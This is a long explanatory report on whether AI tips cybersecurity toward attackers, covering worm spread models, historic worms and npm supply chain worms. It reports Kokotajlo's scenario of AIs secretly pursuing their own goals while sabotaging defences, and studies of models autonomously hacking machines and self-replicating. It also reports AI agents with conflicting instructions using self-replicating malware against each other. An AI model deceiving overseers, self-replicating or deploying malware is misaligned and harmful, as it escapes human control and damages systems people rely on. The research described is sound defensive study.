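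AI's effect on complexity is harder to predict. It lets companies produce much more code, with more connections to other people's code, and if a few AI models write most of it, the same mistake may appear everywhere. But AI can also trace dependencies that human teams don't have time to, and developers can tell it to vary its designs. Lohn doubts that even AI well beyond human ability would make the internet as a whole understandable.

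### Many steps, and many chances to get caught

The usual reply to the argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once is that a break-in takes many steps. An intruder may have to get onto one machine, install software without triggering the antivirus program, gain administrator privileges, move to the machine that holds the data and then send the data out. A mistake at any step can end the attempt.

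Both arguments are right, and a calculation shows how. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one. The intruder gets through unnoticed with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and a persistent attacker who makes ten separate attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender instead notices each step 30% of the time, a single attempt succeeds less than 3% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to about 25%. Detection can therefore be fairly weak at each step and still be good overall. The attacker can respond by making a thousand attempts instead of ten, but the defender may learn from each failure.

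Some attacks take hardly any steps. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let anyone on the internet read other people's private information from a website's server. Defenders have no time to contain attacks like this, so they have to rely entirely on prevention.

AI speeds up both intruders and the people looking for them, and Lohn doesn't claim to know which effect is larger. But defenders own the machines, and AI should make that a bigger advantage. They can run a large AI model inside their network and have it monitor everything that happens there. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's computers or send a lot of data to a bigger model elsewhere, and either could expose the intruder. Expert AI could also configure a small company's network about as well as a large company's staff would.

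Defenders can limit the worst case by keeping backups, paper ballots and manual controls, but this advantage may also weaken. If AI runs more of the machinery, owners may remove the manual controls or let staff forget how to use them. Lohn's example is a self-driving car with no steering wheel, whose passengers can't take over after an attack.

### Skill, organisation and the cost of Stuxnet

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that the balance depends on how well each side manages complicated technology and how complicated its goals are. She thinks it is a mistake to say that the technology favours either side. Attackers often look stronger because stealing some files is a simpler goal than protecting a whole network, and because many organisations manage their networks badly. Attackers lose much of this advantage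 when their goals become complicated.

Slayton also wants to include benefits. She compares the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost. An attack can therefore be worth making even if it costs far more than the defence.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges and that became public in 2010. In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. The attackers delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Much of their spending went on intelligence. To damage a centrifuge without anyone noticing, they had to know how engineers controlled the pressure inside it, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. Still, both sides seem to have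 valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so the cost was unlikely to deter either of them.

One case can't support a general theory of cost. Valeriano (2017) objects in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Healey similarly compares relying on Stuxnet to studying the world car industry through Rolls-Royce. Slayton replies that Stuxnet is worth studying because other states want to do the same thing, and points out that Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. She accepts that her figures are accurate only to the nearest factor of ten.

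The critics are right about ordinary crime, since a ransomware gang doesn't need to understand industrial equipment such as centrifuges. But Slayton's argument is relevant to the worst outcomes. A digital attack would have to do serious physical damage to rival a bomb or an epidemic, and she finds that the attacker's costs rise fastest when the goal is physical damage.

Slayton and Healey also disagree about whether a systemwide balance exists. Slayton calls the balance "dyadic, not systemic", meaning that it belongs to a particular pair of opponents. That description fits Stuxnet, but not the gang with 10,000 targets, whose profit depends on all of them together. Slayton's emphasis on skill has become more important since 2017. Organisations used to build up skill slowly, by hiring and training people. If they can now rent much of it from an AI company, the balance between two opponents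 could change within months.

### Much harm and no catastrophe

The case for a rough balance starts from the historical record. In 2010 *The Economist* illustrated "cyber war" with a city skyline under attack, and the US defence secretary Leon Panetta later warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". Nothing on that scale has happened, and *The Digital Security Equilibrium* (2025), an essay by the Oxford professor Ciaran Martin for the Blavatnik School of Government, tries to explain why.

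Cyberattacks have done serious harm. Two attacks within six weeks in 2017, one North Korean and one Russian, together cost more than $10 billion. Deaths are harder to count, because patients in a hospital under attack may already be critically ill. A University of Minnesota study estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Those deaths are terrible, but they are very few compared with the deaths from a pandemic.

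Ciaran Martin thinks this "equilibrium" exists partly because people rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled a huge number of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely, using backup communications and manual flying. Railway signals are similarly designed to stop trains when they fail. Healthcare is the main exception.

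He also argues that only a few states can carry out the most destructive attacks, and that those states consider the risk of retaliation first. Defenders can use many of the same tools as attackers, such as programs that scan the internet for unpatched machines. Each side gains an advantage at times, but attackers have never had a general advantage.

A broader version of the argument is that technology rarely changes the balance much in any field. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither overrun the internet nor disappeared. Death rates in war have shown little trend since 1400, despite the arrival of tanks and aircraft. Reading a human genome has also become far cheaper without any obvious rise in biological attacks. One explanation is that most attackers have to defend themselves too. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and a criminal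 gang has to protect its own computers from the police and rival gangs.

This broader argument is weak, because its evidence doesn't measure the balance between attack and defence. War deaths depend heavily on how many people governments are willing to lose, and the share of online business that criminals damage depends on how much people dare to put online. If defences had been much worse, we might have a smaller internet with about the same share of damage. Encryption has also shifted the balance a long way towards defenders. The Allies could read German military messages in the Second World War, but anyone can now download a cipher that no government is known to be able to break. Even if the long-run average is stable, a temporary swing towards attackers could be catastrophic, since war deaths have risen more than tenfold in bad years.

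### Good defences or restrained attackers?

Ciaran Martin's narrower observation is much stronger, but the absence of a catastrophe has several possible causes. Defences may be good, catastrophic attacks may be too difficult, or the people able to carry them out may not want to. These explanations have very different implications for the future.

Some of the best evidence that attackers are holding back comes from Chinese hacking. Withers reports that US intelligence agencies have confirmed extensive Chinese intrusions into American critical infrastructure, which they think are preparation for sabotage in a crisis. Ciaran Martin cites a US assessment that China is unlikely to use this ability outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. Defenders have already failed to keep the hackers out of those networks, so the lack of damage there is evidence of China's intentions and very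 little evidence of good defences. Lohn warns against expecting low-impact attacks to continue just because they were normal while the major cyber powers were mostly at peace with each other.

Ukraine is a better test, because in 2022 Russia had skilled hackers, years of practice on Ukrainian targets and an obvious motive. Cyberattacks played a modest part in the invasion, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Withers attributes much of this to how long they take. A sophisticated attack can require months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready for the right day. Lohn also mentions the suggestion that Russia's hackers didn't get enough warning to prepare. This evidence suggests that the difficulty of cyberattacks helped protect Ukraine, along with any restraint by Russia.

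The difficulty of carrying out a destructive attack does offer protection, but much of that difficulty lies in the skilled labour required, which AI is making cheaper. The same change affects terrorists, who have had the motive for such an attack but not the ability. This part of the equilibrium worries Ciaran Martin most, since groups that want destruction for its own sake won't weigh up retaliation as a government does. Companies can try to keep the strongest models away from these groups, but CSIS's *Who Pays?* notes reports of unauthorised use of Mythos even while Anthropic heavily restricted access.

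Blank goes further in *Anthropic Mythos*, arguing that because AI attack tools are improving so quickly, "there's no stable equilibrium to return to". Defenders would have to keep increasing their investment just to stay level. Blank hopes that defensive AI will eventually create a new balance, so he and Ciaran Martin disagree mainly about how bad the period in between will be.

The record therefore supports the conclusion that manual backups have kept accidents and attacks from killing many people, and that owners can choose to keep those backups. It provides much less evidence about whether networks could withstand a capable attacker who wanted to do as much damage as possible, because few such attackers have tried.

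### Whether defences arrive in time

Even very good defensive technology protects only the people who have it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario that Buterin was answering, makes this the main point of his reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, and that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could put the countermeasures in place quickly. But he doesn't expect such a rival to exist when it matters.

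In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies absorb or crush their competitors, and their AIs secretly have goals of their own. Those AIs would then design everyone's defences. They could fund impressive safety projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them. Kokotajlo thinks outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary disagreement about priorities. He also fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose, because the leader could think of an attack that the other hadn't prepared for.

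Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, disputed this in the discussion below Kokotajlo's reply. Davidson thinks a six-month lag might not matter much if factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. He also suggests asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defences, so that an AI that left out a good idea would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that a company that already trusted its AI would act on that suspicion. He accepts that slower AI progress would leave more room for defences, so part of their disagreement is about how fast AI will progress.

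His reply depends on AIs deceiving their makers, but the point about timing applies even if they don't. Buterin himself accepts that attackers would gain for as long as only they had the best tool for finding flaws.

The positions differ on these points of fact:

- whether the best search for flaws also finds everything that weaker searches find, or always leaves some behind for attackers;
- whether AI speeds up detection and response more than it speeds up break-ins;
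- how many organisations one successful attack can reach through software, suppliers and services they share;
- how soon fixes and defensive tools reach the organisations that need them, including those with no security staff;
- whether hospitals, power companies and transport systems can still operate safely when their computers fail;
- whether people who want mass destruction can get abilities that only a few governments used to have.

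## Whether a computer worm can be stopped in time

A gang can attack 10,000 companies by releasing one worm instead of attacking each company separately, because every machine the worm takes over begins attacking others. This makes worms the hardest digital attacks to contain. Even a patch written and sent out overnight doesn't help much if the worm reached every vulnerable machine the previous evening.

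The fastest worms so far have been scanning worms. A scanning worm picks an internet address at random, sends its exploit there and tries another. Most attempts fail because most addresses belong to no machine or to a machine without the flaw the worm exploits. When an attempt succeeds, the new copy starts trying addresses too, without anyone having to open an attachment or click on anything.

### How fast a scanning worm grows

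Researchers model this growth with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists also use for infections:

dI/dt = K·I·(1 − I/N)

Here N is the number of vulnerable machines, I is the number infected, and dI/dt is the rate at which I is rising. K is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per second at the start. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines the worm hasn't reached yet. Early on this share is close to 1, so the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / K seconds, or about 0.69 / K. Once the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines, half the vulnerable machines it hits are already infected, so each copy finds new victims at half the original rate.

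The rate at which a worm initially spreads, K, depends on how it searches for victims. The addressing system that these worms scanned has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. If N machines have the flaw and each infected machine tries r addresses a second, then K = r·N / 2^32. If twice as many machines have the flaw, the worm has twice as many possible victims and finds them twice as fast. This is a strong argument against monoculture, the wide use of the same software.

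The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software of the same kind as Parcelbook's. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an initial doubling time of 8.5 ± 1 seconds and a minimum of about 75,000 infected machines. The doubling time gives K = 0.693 / 8.5, or about 0.082 per second.

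If the worm starts on one machine, the solution of the equation is I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−Kt)). This reaches N/2 when e^(Kt) = N − 1, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines:

t = ln(74,999) / 0.0815 ≈ 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes

In this ideal model, Slammer has infected about 130 machines after one minute, so an observer would have seen almost nothing by then. It reaches about 14,000 machines after two minutes and 73,000 after three.

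Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In the model this takes under three minutes, but the real worm slowed down because its traffic filled the network. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, but Slammer could send its packet without waiting. Each infected machine therefore sent packets as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase.

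After about three minutes, the copies together were trying 55 million addresses a second and many links were full. New copies then had to share capacity with old ones, so they added little to the total. Divided among 75,000 machines, 55 million attempts a second is about 730 each, less than a fifth of the early rate. Some networks also collapsed under the load, which cut off the copies inside them.

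Most of the harm came from this congestion, because Slammer contained no code to damage anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in Bank of America's cash machine network and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

People responded quickly, and within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's packets. But an hour is long enough for more than 420 doublings at the worm's initial rate of one every 8.5 seconds, and it needed only about 16 to reach all its victims. The filters relieved the network but protected almost no machines. The defenders were lucky that the worm used a channel few essential services needed, so blocking it did little harm. If the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have caused more disruption than the worm did.

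Repairing infected servers went much better than containing the worm. An expert quoted in IT World Canada said Slammer was easy to remove by restarting the server, patching it or closing the channel. However, the potential damage depended on what the worm's author had chosen to write. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied Slammer, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the victims' hard drives.

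Slammer was not close to the theoretical speed limit, because it wasted most of its packets on randomly guessed addresses. Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated a version that started with a list of every vulnerable machine in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004). It reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

### How quickly defenders would have to react

An automatic defence could react faster than people. When Slammer struck, a paper on how fast such a defence would need to be was already awaiting publication. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm resembling Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten addresses a second.

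The researchers compared two defences. With address blacklisting, networks refuse all traffic from machines that defenders have identified as infected. With content filtering, networks recognise the worm's data and drop it, whichever machine sends it. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They required this in 95% of simulated outbreaks because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines early can spread much faster than average.

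The first simulations assumed ideal conditions, in which every machine takes part and all are notified of an infection at the same moment. Blacklisting worked if the system reacted within 20 minutes, and content filtering worked if it reacted within two hours. Content filtering allows more time because identifying the worm once is enough to block every copy, whereas blacklisting requires each infected machine to be identified before it infects another.

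Faster worms leave defenders much less time. Against a worm trying 100 addresses a second, defenders who wanted to keep infections to 10% had 3 minutes to start blacklisting or 18 minutes to start content filtering. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer was close to this faster worm, because in the growth equation its 75,000 vulnerable machines, each trying 4,000 addresses a second, are equivalent to 360,000 machines each trying about 830. Stopping it would have required every network in the world to respond correctly within roughly two minutes.

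The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They used a map of the internet's connections from the day of the Code Red outbreak and kept the reaction time at two hours. When three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When only the 40 largest internet providers filtered traffic, it infected under 5%, because traffic between small networks usually passes through large ones. But with a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, even the 100 largest providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm kept spreading through the tiny share of routes they didn't cover.

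*Internet Quarantine* concludes that containment has to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly all the internet's paths, and that building such a system would be "very challenging". The study is slightly too pessimistic about Code Red, because its simulated worm doubles about every 14 minutes, while the real one took about 37. Security companies can also now send a new detection rule to millions of machines within minutes, which nobody could do in 2003. But the study assumes that defenders always recognise the worm correctly, and a false alarm that blocked legitimate traffic worldwide would be a disaster.

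### What ended the worst outbreaks

Code Red spread on 19 July 2001 through Microsoft's web server software and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Network managers protected some networks by blocking its traffic by hand. The worm stopped spreading only because its author had programmed it to switch to flooding the White House website on the 20th of the month, and it started spreading again on 1 August. Microsoft had published a patch a month before the outbreak, but *Internet Quarantine* notes that most affected machines took another sixteen days to get it, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks.

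WannaCry appeared in May 2017. It encrypted files so that its makers could demand money for their return, apparently to raise funds for North Korea. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw in March.

Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a meaningless web address, and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the address until a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed it in the code and registered it to track the worm. New copies then began to get an answer and shut down. The attack had lasted seven hours. Hutchins helped contain the worm, but only because North Korea's programmers had left an off switch in the code and he triggered it by chance.

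NotPetya followed in June 2017, as part of Russia's campaign against Ukraine. The attackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, a tax program used by many firms in Ukraine, and sent the worm to its customers as an ordinary update, so it started inside their firewalls. It then spread through the same leaked exploit as WannaCry. It also stole administrators' passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could spread from an unpatched machine to a fully patched one on the same network.

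Nobody found a kill switch for NotPetya. It mainly looked for machines to infect on the networks its victims were connected to, and it disabled each machine within about an hour, so it spread through those networks very quickly and then ran out of targets. The damage was unusually hard to repair because NotPetya, which looked like ransomware, corrupted the records a computer needs to start up and find its files, and paying the ransom didn't restore them.

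| Worm | How long a patch had existed | Machines infected | What ended the spread | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 1 month | about 360,000 | a date in its own code | over $2.6 billion, with later strains |
| Slammer, 2003 | 6 months | at least 75,000 | almost no vulnerable machines left | no reliable estimate |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 2 months | about 230,000 | an accidental off switch | about $1 billion |
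| NotPetya, 2017 | 3 months | about 670,000 | few machines left within reach | about $10 billion |

The 2017 cost figures come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI. Halstead and Righetti distrust the older figures for worm damage in general, because nobody can check how consultancies and news sites arrived at them. They also think modest changes to WannaCry or NotPetya could have raised the damage to around $100 billion.

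All four worms used N-days, so defenders could have prevented every outbreak, except where NotPetya used stolen passwords. But no planned containment system stopped any of them. Once the worms were spreading, the outcome depended mostly on their creators' decisions and mistakes.

### Why such worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen appeared from 1999 to 2004. The other four were Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008 and two in 2017. The list includes only worms that somebody publicly blamed for more than $800 million in damage, and those damage figures are unreliable. Still, many of the early worms infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines, and Halstead and Righetti think the decline is real.

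Most early worms spread by email, and better filters stopped much of that email. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly because of worms, and in 2004 it changed the default settings of Windows XP to encourage automatic updates. The share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%.

Suppose automatic updates had protected 67,500 of Slammer's victims, or nine tenths of them, in advance. In the growth equation, the number of vulnerable machines, N, would fall to 7,500. The growth rate, K, would also fall tenfold, so the worm would double every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5. It would still reach half of its remaining victims in about 18 minutes, far too fast for people to contain it.

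Firewalls and address translation also made many machines unreachable from outside their networks. A firewall refuses connections that nobody inside the network asked for, and Microsoft turned one on by default in Windows XP in 2004. Address translation lets all the devices in a home share one public internet address. When a worm sends a packet to that address, the router usually has no instruction about which device should receive it, so it drops the packet. Home users got this protection automatically because internet providers supplied the routers to save addresses. Neither barrier stops a worm from spreading once it is inside a network, as NotPetya did.

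Criminals also had less reason to use worms. A worm that spreads worldwide attracts police in many countries, and may infect machines in the one country that had been tolerating its creators. Conficker infected around ten million machines, but the Ukrainian gang behind it never used them for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention. Someone with an exploit powerful enough for a worldwide worm can also usually earn more by using it quietly. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in its design, while North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one targeted theft.

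The decline is therefore a success for prevention, though changes in criminal business account for some of it. It isn't evidence that defenders have learned to contain fast worms. The events of 2017 come close to an experiment on whether they have. Johansmeyer's list has no major new worm for the eight years before. Then the Shadow Brokers published a set of first-rate exploits, and two of the most expensive cyberattacks in history followed within about two months.

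Worms also continued to spread among cheap devices by scanning. In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers by trying factory-set passwords. Many such devices are connected directly to the internet, and their owners seldom update them. Other worms have spread without scanning, including through the registries from which programmers download shared code.

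### Whether AI could bring them back

AI could help someone write a fast traditional worm, or it could run inside a worm and direct the attack as the worm spreads. These possibilities call for different defences.

Halstead and Righetti study traditional worms. They argue that the main obstacle to making a destructive one is writing what they call an elite exploit, which gives an attacker at least administrator-level control of a machine, works on more than ten million systems and needs no action from the victim. This is much harder than all the other work involved. Many people would probably release such a worm if they could. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) in their survey thought it 99% likely that at least one hobbyist would be willing to in a given year. Estimates for organised criminal groups differed widely, with a median of 90% among the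 superforecasters but only 4% from Halstead and Righetti.

Halstead and Righetti also asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only about 20 people answered, and very few were security experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Most of them expected AI to reach this level around 2029 or 2031. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates are conservative, because Claude Mythos is much better than earlier models at writing exploits.

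Such a worm could be worse than its predecessors if it used a zero-day, a flaw that an AI had found and nobody else knew about. Automatic updates would have nothing to install until the software maker wrote a patch, so much of the progress since 2004 wouldn't help before then. A worm as fast as Slammer would already have finished spreading.

A worm could instead carry its own AI model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Huang and Papernot, June 2026) describes a prototype built at the University of Toronto and tested on an isolated network. The worm analyzed each machine it encountered and devised an attack for it, using a freely available model that ran on the machines it had already taken over. The attacker therefore paid nothing for each new infection, and no AI company could block the worm's access to the model.

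eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), an interview with Papernot, explains why this would make a worm harder to stop. A traditional worm uses a fixed set of flaws, so fixing those flaws protects a machine. An adaptive worm can look for whatever happens to be wrong, including a reused password or a badly configured database, for which no software patch exists. It would also weaken content filtering. *Internet Quarantine* noted that if every copy of a worm looked different, defenders would need a new filter for each infected machine, and filtering would do no better than blacklisting.

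The Toronto test made the worm's job easier, however. The consultancy Eraneos points out that the researchers deliberately put known flaws on the network and that the worm didn't discover any new ones. The same caution applies to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI models vulnerable machines to break into and copy a model onto. A model small enough to run on one high-end processor copied itself in 33% of attempts. If every copy did that well outside the test, the number of copies would keep growing as long as each tried, on average, slightly more than three suitable targets. Real networks have fewer easy targets and people monitoring them, but the models have improved quickly. The best of the previous generation succeeded 6% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% when it copied a smaller model instead of itself.

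Sceptics point to the size of the models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably look suspicious, and that a model as powerful as Mythos needs too much computing power to spread this way. This is a good objection for the largest models, but it is weaker for small ones, which can be compressed to a few gigabytes, and weaker still in homes, where nobody monitors the network.

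In Anthropic's study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated in October that small models could be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In their tests, a small model got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, while some larger models could complete the whole process in a simplified test.

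Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about two months to grow from one device to a million, whereas Slammer's whole outbreak took minutes. People would have time to notice it, study it and block infected devices, and blacklisting could work even if it took hours. Reaching every device would be difficult, and a few surviving copies could start the outbreak again. The worm would have no central point to shut down, and the owner of an infected oven might never learn of the infection or have any way to remove it.

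Papernot stresses that a person launches these worms. The launch may not always be deliberate. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three AI agents with conflicting instructions for the same programming project used self-replicating malware against one another. Papernot wants governments to make companies report security incidents. Outside researchers now learn only what AI developers choose to publish, so they may have to start designing a defence when a worm is already spreading.

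## Whether trusted software updates can be kept safe

Automatic updates did much to end the era of large scanning worms. But an attacker who controls the update channel can use it to deliver malicious code to millions of machines overnight. Firewalls let an update in because the machine requested it, and it may run without anyone clicking. This is a supply chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. NotPetya began this way, with a malicious update to a tax program. So the fact that fixes are easy to copy to every machine helps defenders only if attackers can't use the channel that delivers them.

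### How software reaches its users

The programmers of Parcelbook, the invented delivery program, didn't write all of its code. To read the dates that warehouse staff type in, they used a free component, or package, written by a stranger. That package uses other packages, which use others in turn. All the packages a program needs, directly or indirectly, are called its dependencies. Programmers who choose 20 packages may end up with several hundred in their program.

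Programmers get packages from a registry, a public store where a computer can fetch any package by name. The largest is npm, which serves JavaScript, the language that runs in web browsers. It belongs to GitHub, a Microsoft company that also stores the source code of many projects. Each package has one or more maintainers, often unpaid volunteers, who publish new numbered versions. A program that publishes for a maintainer usually needs a token, which works like a long password.

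People write software as source code, and a build system turns that into the finished program. Many projects use a rented server that starts automatically whenever there is new code, downloads the dependencies, builds the program and publishes it. The server often holds access tokens for these jobs, which makes it a good place for an attacker to steal them.

Finally, the company signs the program. Its computer reduces the file to a short number, called a fingerprint, and combines that with the company's secret key to make a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If somebody changes even one character of the file on its way to the customer, the fingerprint no longer matches and the customer's computer can refuse the update. But the signature does not reveal changes made before the company signed the file.

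### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sold a program called Orion that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the company in 2019 and later put a small piece of malware on its build server. Whenever the server built Orion, the malware swapped one file of source code for a tainted copy, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds' programmers saw nothing wrong in their code, and the company signed the tainted version of Orion with its own key.

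From March 2020, about 18,000 customers downloaded the tainted Orion updates. The attackers exploited only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, under 1% of those customers. They stayed hidden for almost nine months after the first tainted update, until the security company FireEye investigated a second phone that someone had registered to an employee's account and traced the break-in to Orion.

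XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with almost every version of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and, after a long period of useful work, gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor. On some systems it would have let the holder of a secret key take over a machine through its remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor five weeks later while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and frequently updated editions of Linux, and nobody has found a victim.

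Prevention failed in both cases, and discovery depended on one alert person or team noticing something small. If Freund had ignored the half-second delay, the backdoor would probably have reached the stable editions that run a large share of the world's servers. The damage from SolarWinds also depended heavily on the attackers' aims. They were spies who wanted to stay hidden, but someone with the same access who wanted destruction could have tried to wipe the disks of 18,000 organisations at once, as the NotPetya attackers did to the users of a much smaller program.

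### Worms that spread from package to package

Since September 2025, criminals have automated supply chain attacks with worms that spread through package registries. A programmer or a build server installs an infected package, and npm runs a script in it during installation. The script searches the machine for access tokens. When it finds one that can publish to npm, it looks up every package the token's owner controls, adds itself to each, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result. When other people install those packages, the script runs again on their machines. The packages usually still work, so the people who install them have little reason to suspect anything.

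A worm that spreads through trusted updates doesn't have to exploit a software flaw, so a patch can't stop it, and the people who update most diligently are the most exposed. It spreads more slowly than the Slammer worm because it has to wait for someone to install a package, although build servers install packages all day unattended.

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes the first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, which GitHub learned about on 14 September 2025. GitHub reported removing more than 500 compromised packages, but it was probably counting versions, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 versions. GitHub also blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

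A stronger worm, Shai-Hulud 2.0, followed in November. In May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* (2026).

The ChainDrop worm, a descendant of Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) is the fullest early account, written for StepSecurity, which sells protection for build servers. Attackers had taken over the GitHub account of the programmer who maintains keyv, a small component for storing data. At 09:02 UTC they added the worm to keyv's source code, along with a fake test that made the new installation script look like an intended feature.

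Six minutes later, someone using the maintainer's account posted a warning, quoted in Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026): "Do not merge or publish until the repository and credentials are investigated." keyv 6.0.0 appeared on npm anyway at 09:35. The first poisoned package from an unrelated publisher followed three minutes later.

### What ChainDrop's signatures proved

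npm lets projects attach a signed statement, called provenance, to each package. It records which store of source code a package came from, which revision of the code went into it and which automated process built it. Provenance is meant to answer SolarWinds-style attacks, because a plain signature shows only who released a file and provenance shows where it came from.

The 11 packages that the attackers poisoned through the maintainer's account all had valid provenance, because the attackers put their code into the projects' real source code and triggered a release through the projects' own build process. The provenance statement for keyv 6.0.0 correctly identifies the attackers' commit (a recorded change to the code), but as Likhith writes, provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized".

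Missing provenance is more useful as a warning than provenance that is present. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of another popular package, axios, from outside its normal build process. Those versions had no provenance, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether the copies that ChainDrop published by itself had provenance. Likhith, writing on the day of the attack, says the worm generated provenance for the packages it republished. Datadog Security Labs found that the worm ordinarily publishes with stolen npm tokens, which generates no provenance, and that its code for generating provenance runs only inside the build process of one project, OpenSearch. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also ties that code to OpenSearch and never saw it run. The later analyses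 are more convincing because they identify the exact conditions in the code. If they are right, a rule that blocks new versions without provenance when earlier versions had it would have stopped some of the copies, but it would have let through all 11 of the first packages, including the ones with the most users.

### How many packages, and how many machines

Reports of ChainDrop's size range from a few hundred packages to more than 1,300. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a figure of more than 430. Likhith counts 444 by 18:10 UTC on the first day, including 433 that the worm had poisoned by itself. The security company SafeDep also counted 444, according to *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages* (Smith, 2026). "More than 430" is therefore probably an earlier or rounded version of the same total.

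The figure of 1,300 counts package versions, and the worm poisoned several versions of some packages. The headline of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* says packages, but the article reports the security company Aikido's count of 868 packages and 1,381 versions. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly says "package versions".

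The totals still don't agree. Aikido lists almost twice as many packages as StepSecurity but far fewer versions (1,381 against 2,212), so neither list can contain all of the other. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) noted on the first day that nobody could reproduce the broader totals from a complete public list. The figure of 444 has better support because two companies reached it separately, and their version counts differ by only 22.

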